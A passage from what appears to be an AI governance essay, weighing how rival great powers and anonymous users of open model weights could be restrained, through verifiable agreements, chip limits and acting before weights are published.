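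**A rival great power** makes its own laws and may make its own chips. Nobody can force it to comply without unacceptable consequences, so the most promising remedy is an agreement that each side can verify for itself. Shared evidence of danger would help, since a government has less reason to race towards a system it doesn't expect to control. The threat of sabotage may discourage an open bid for dominance, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement, because a mistake could start a war.

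**An anonymous user of open weights** signs no treaty and buys no insurance, and nobody can threaten them without knowing who they are. Limits on chips would also do little to stop them. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold about four copies of GLM-5.3. Their draft concentrates on training, and they acknowledge that governments would need much more invasive controls once merely running a model is dangerous. The time to act is therefore before the weights are published, when the developer is known and its government can still stop it. After that, other people have to rely on defences such as repairing software and screening orders for dangerous biological materials.
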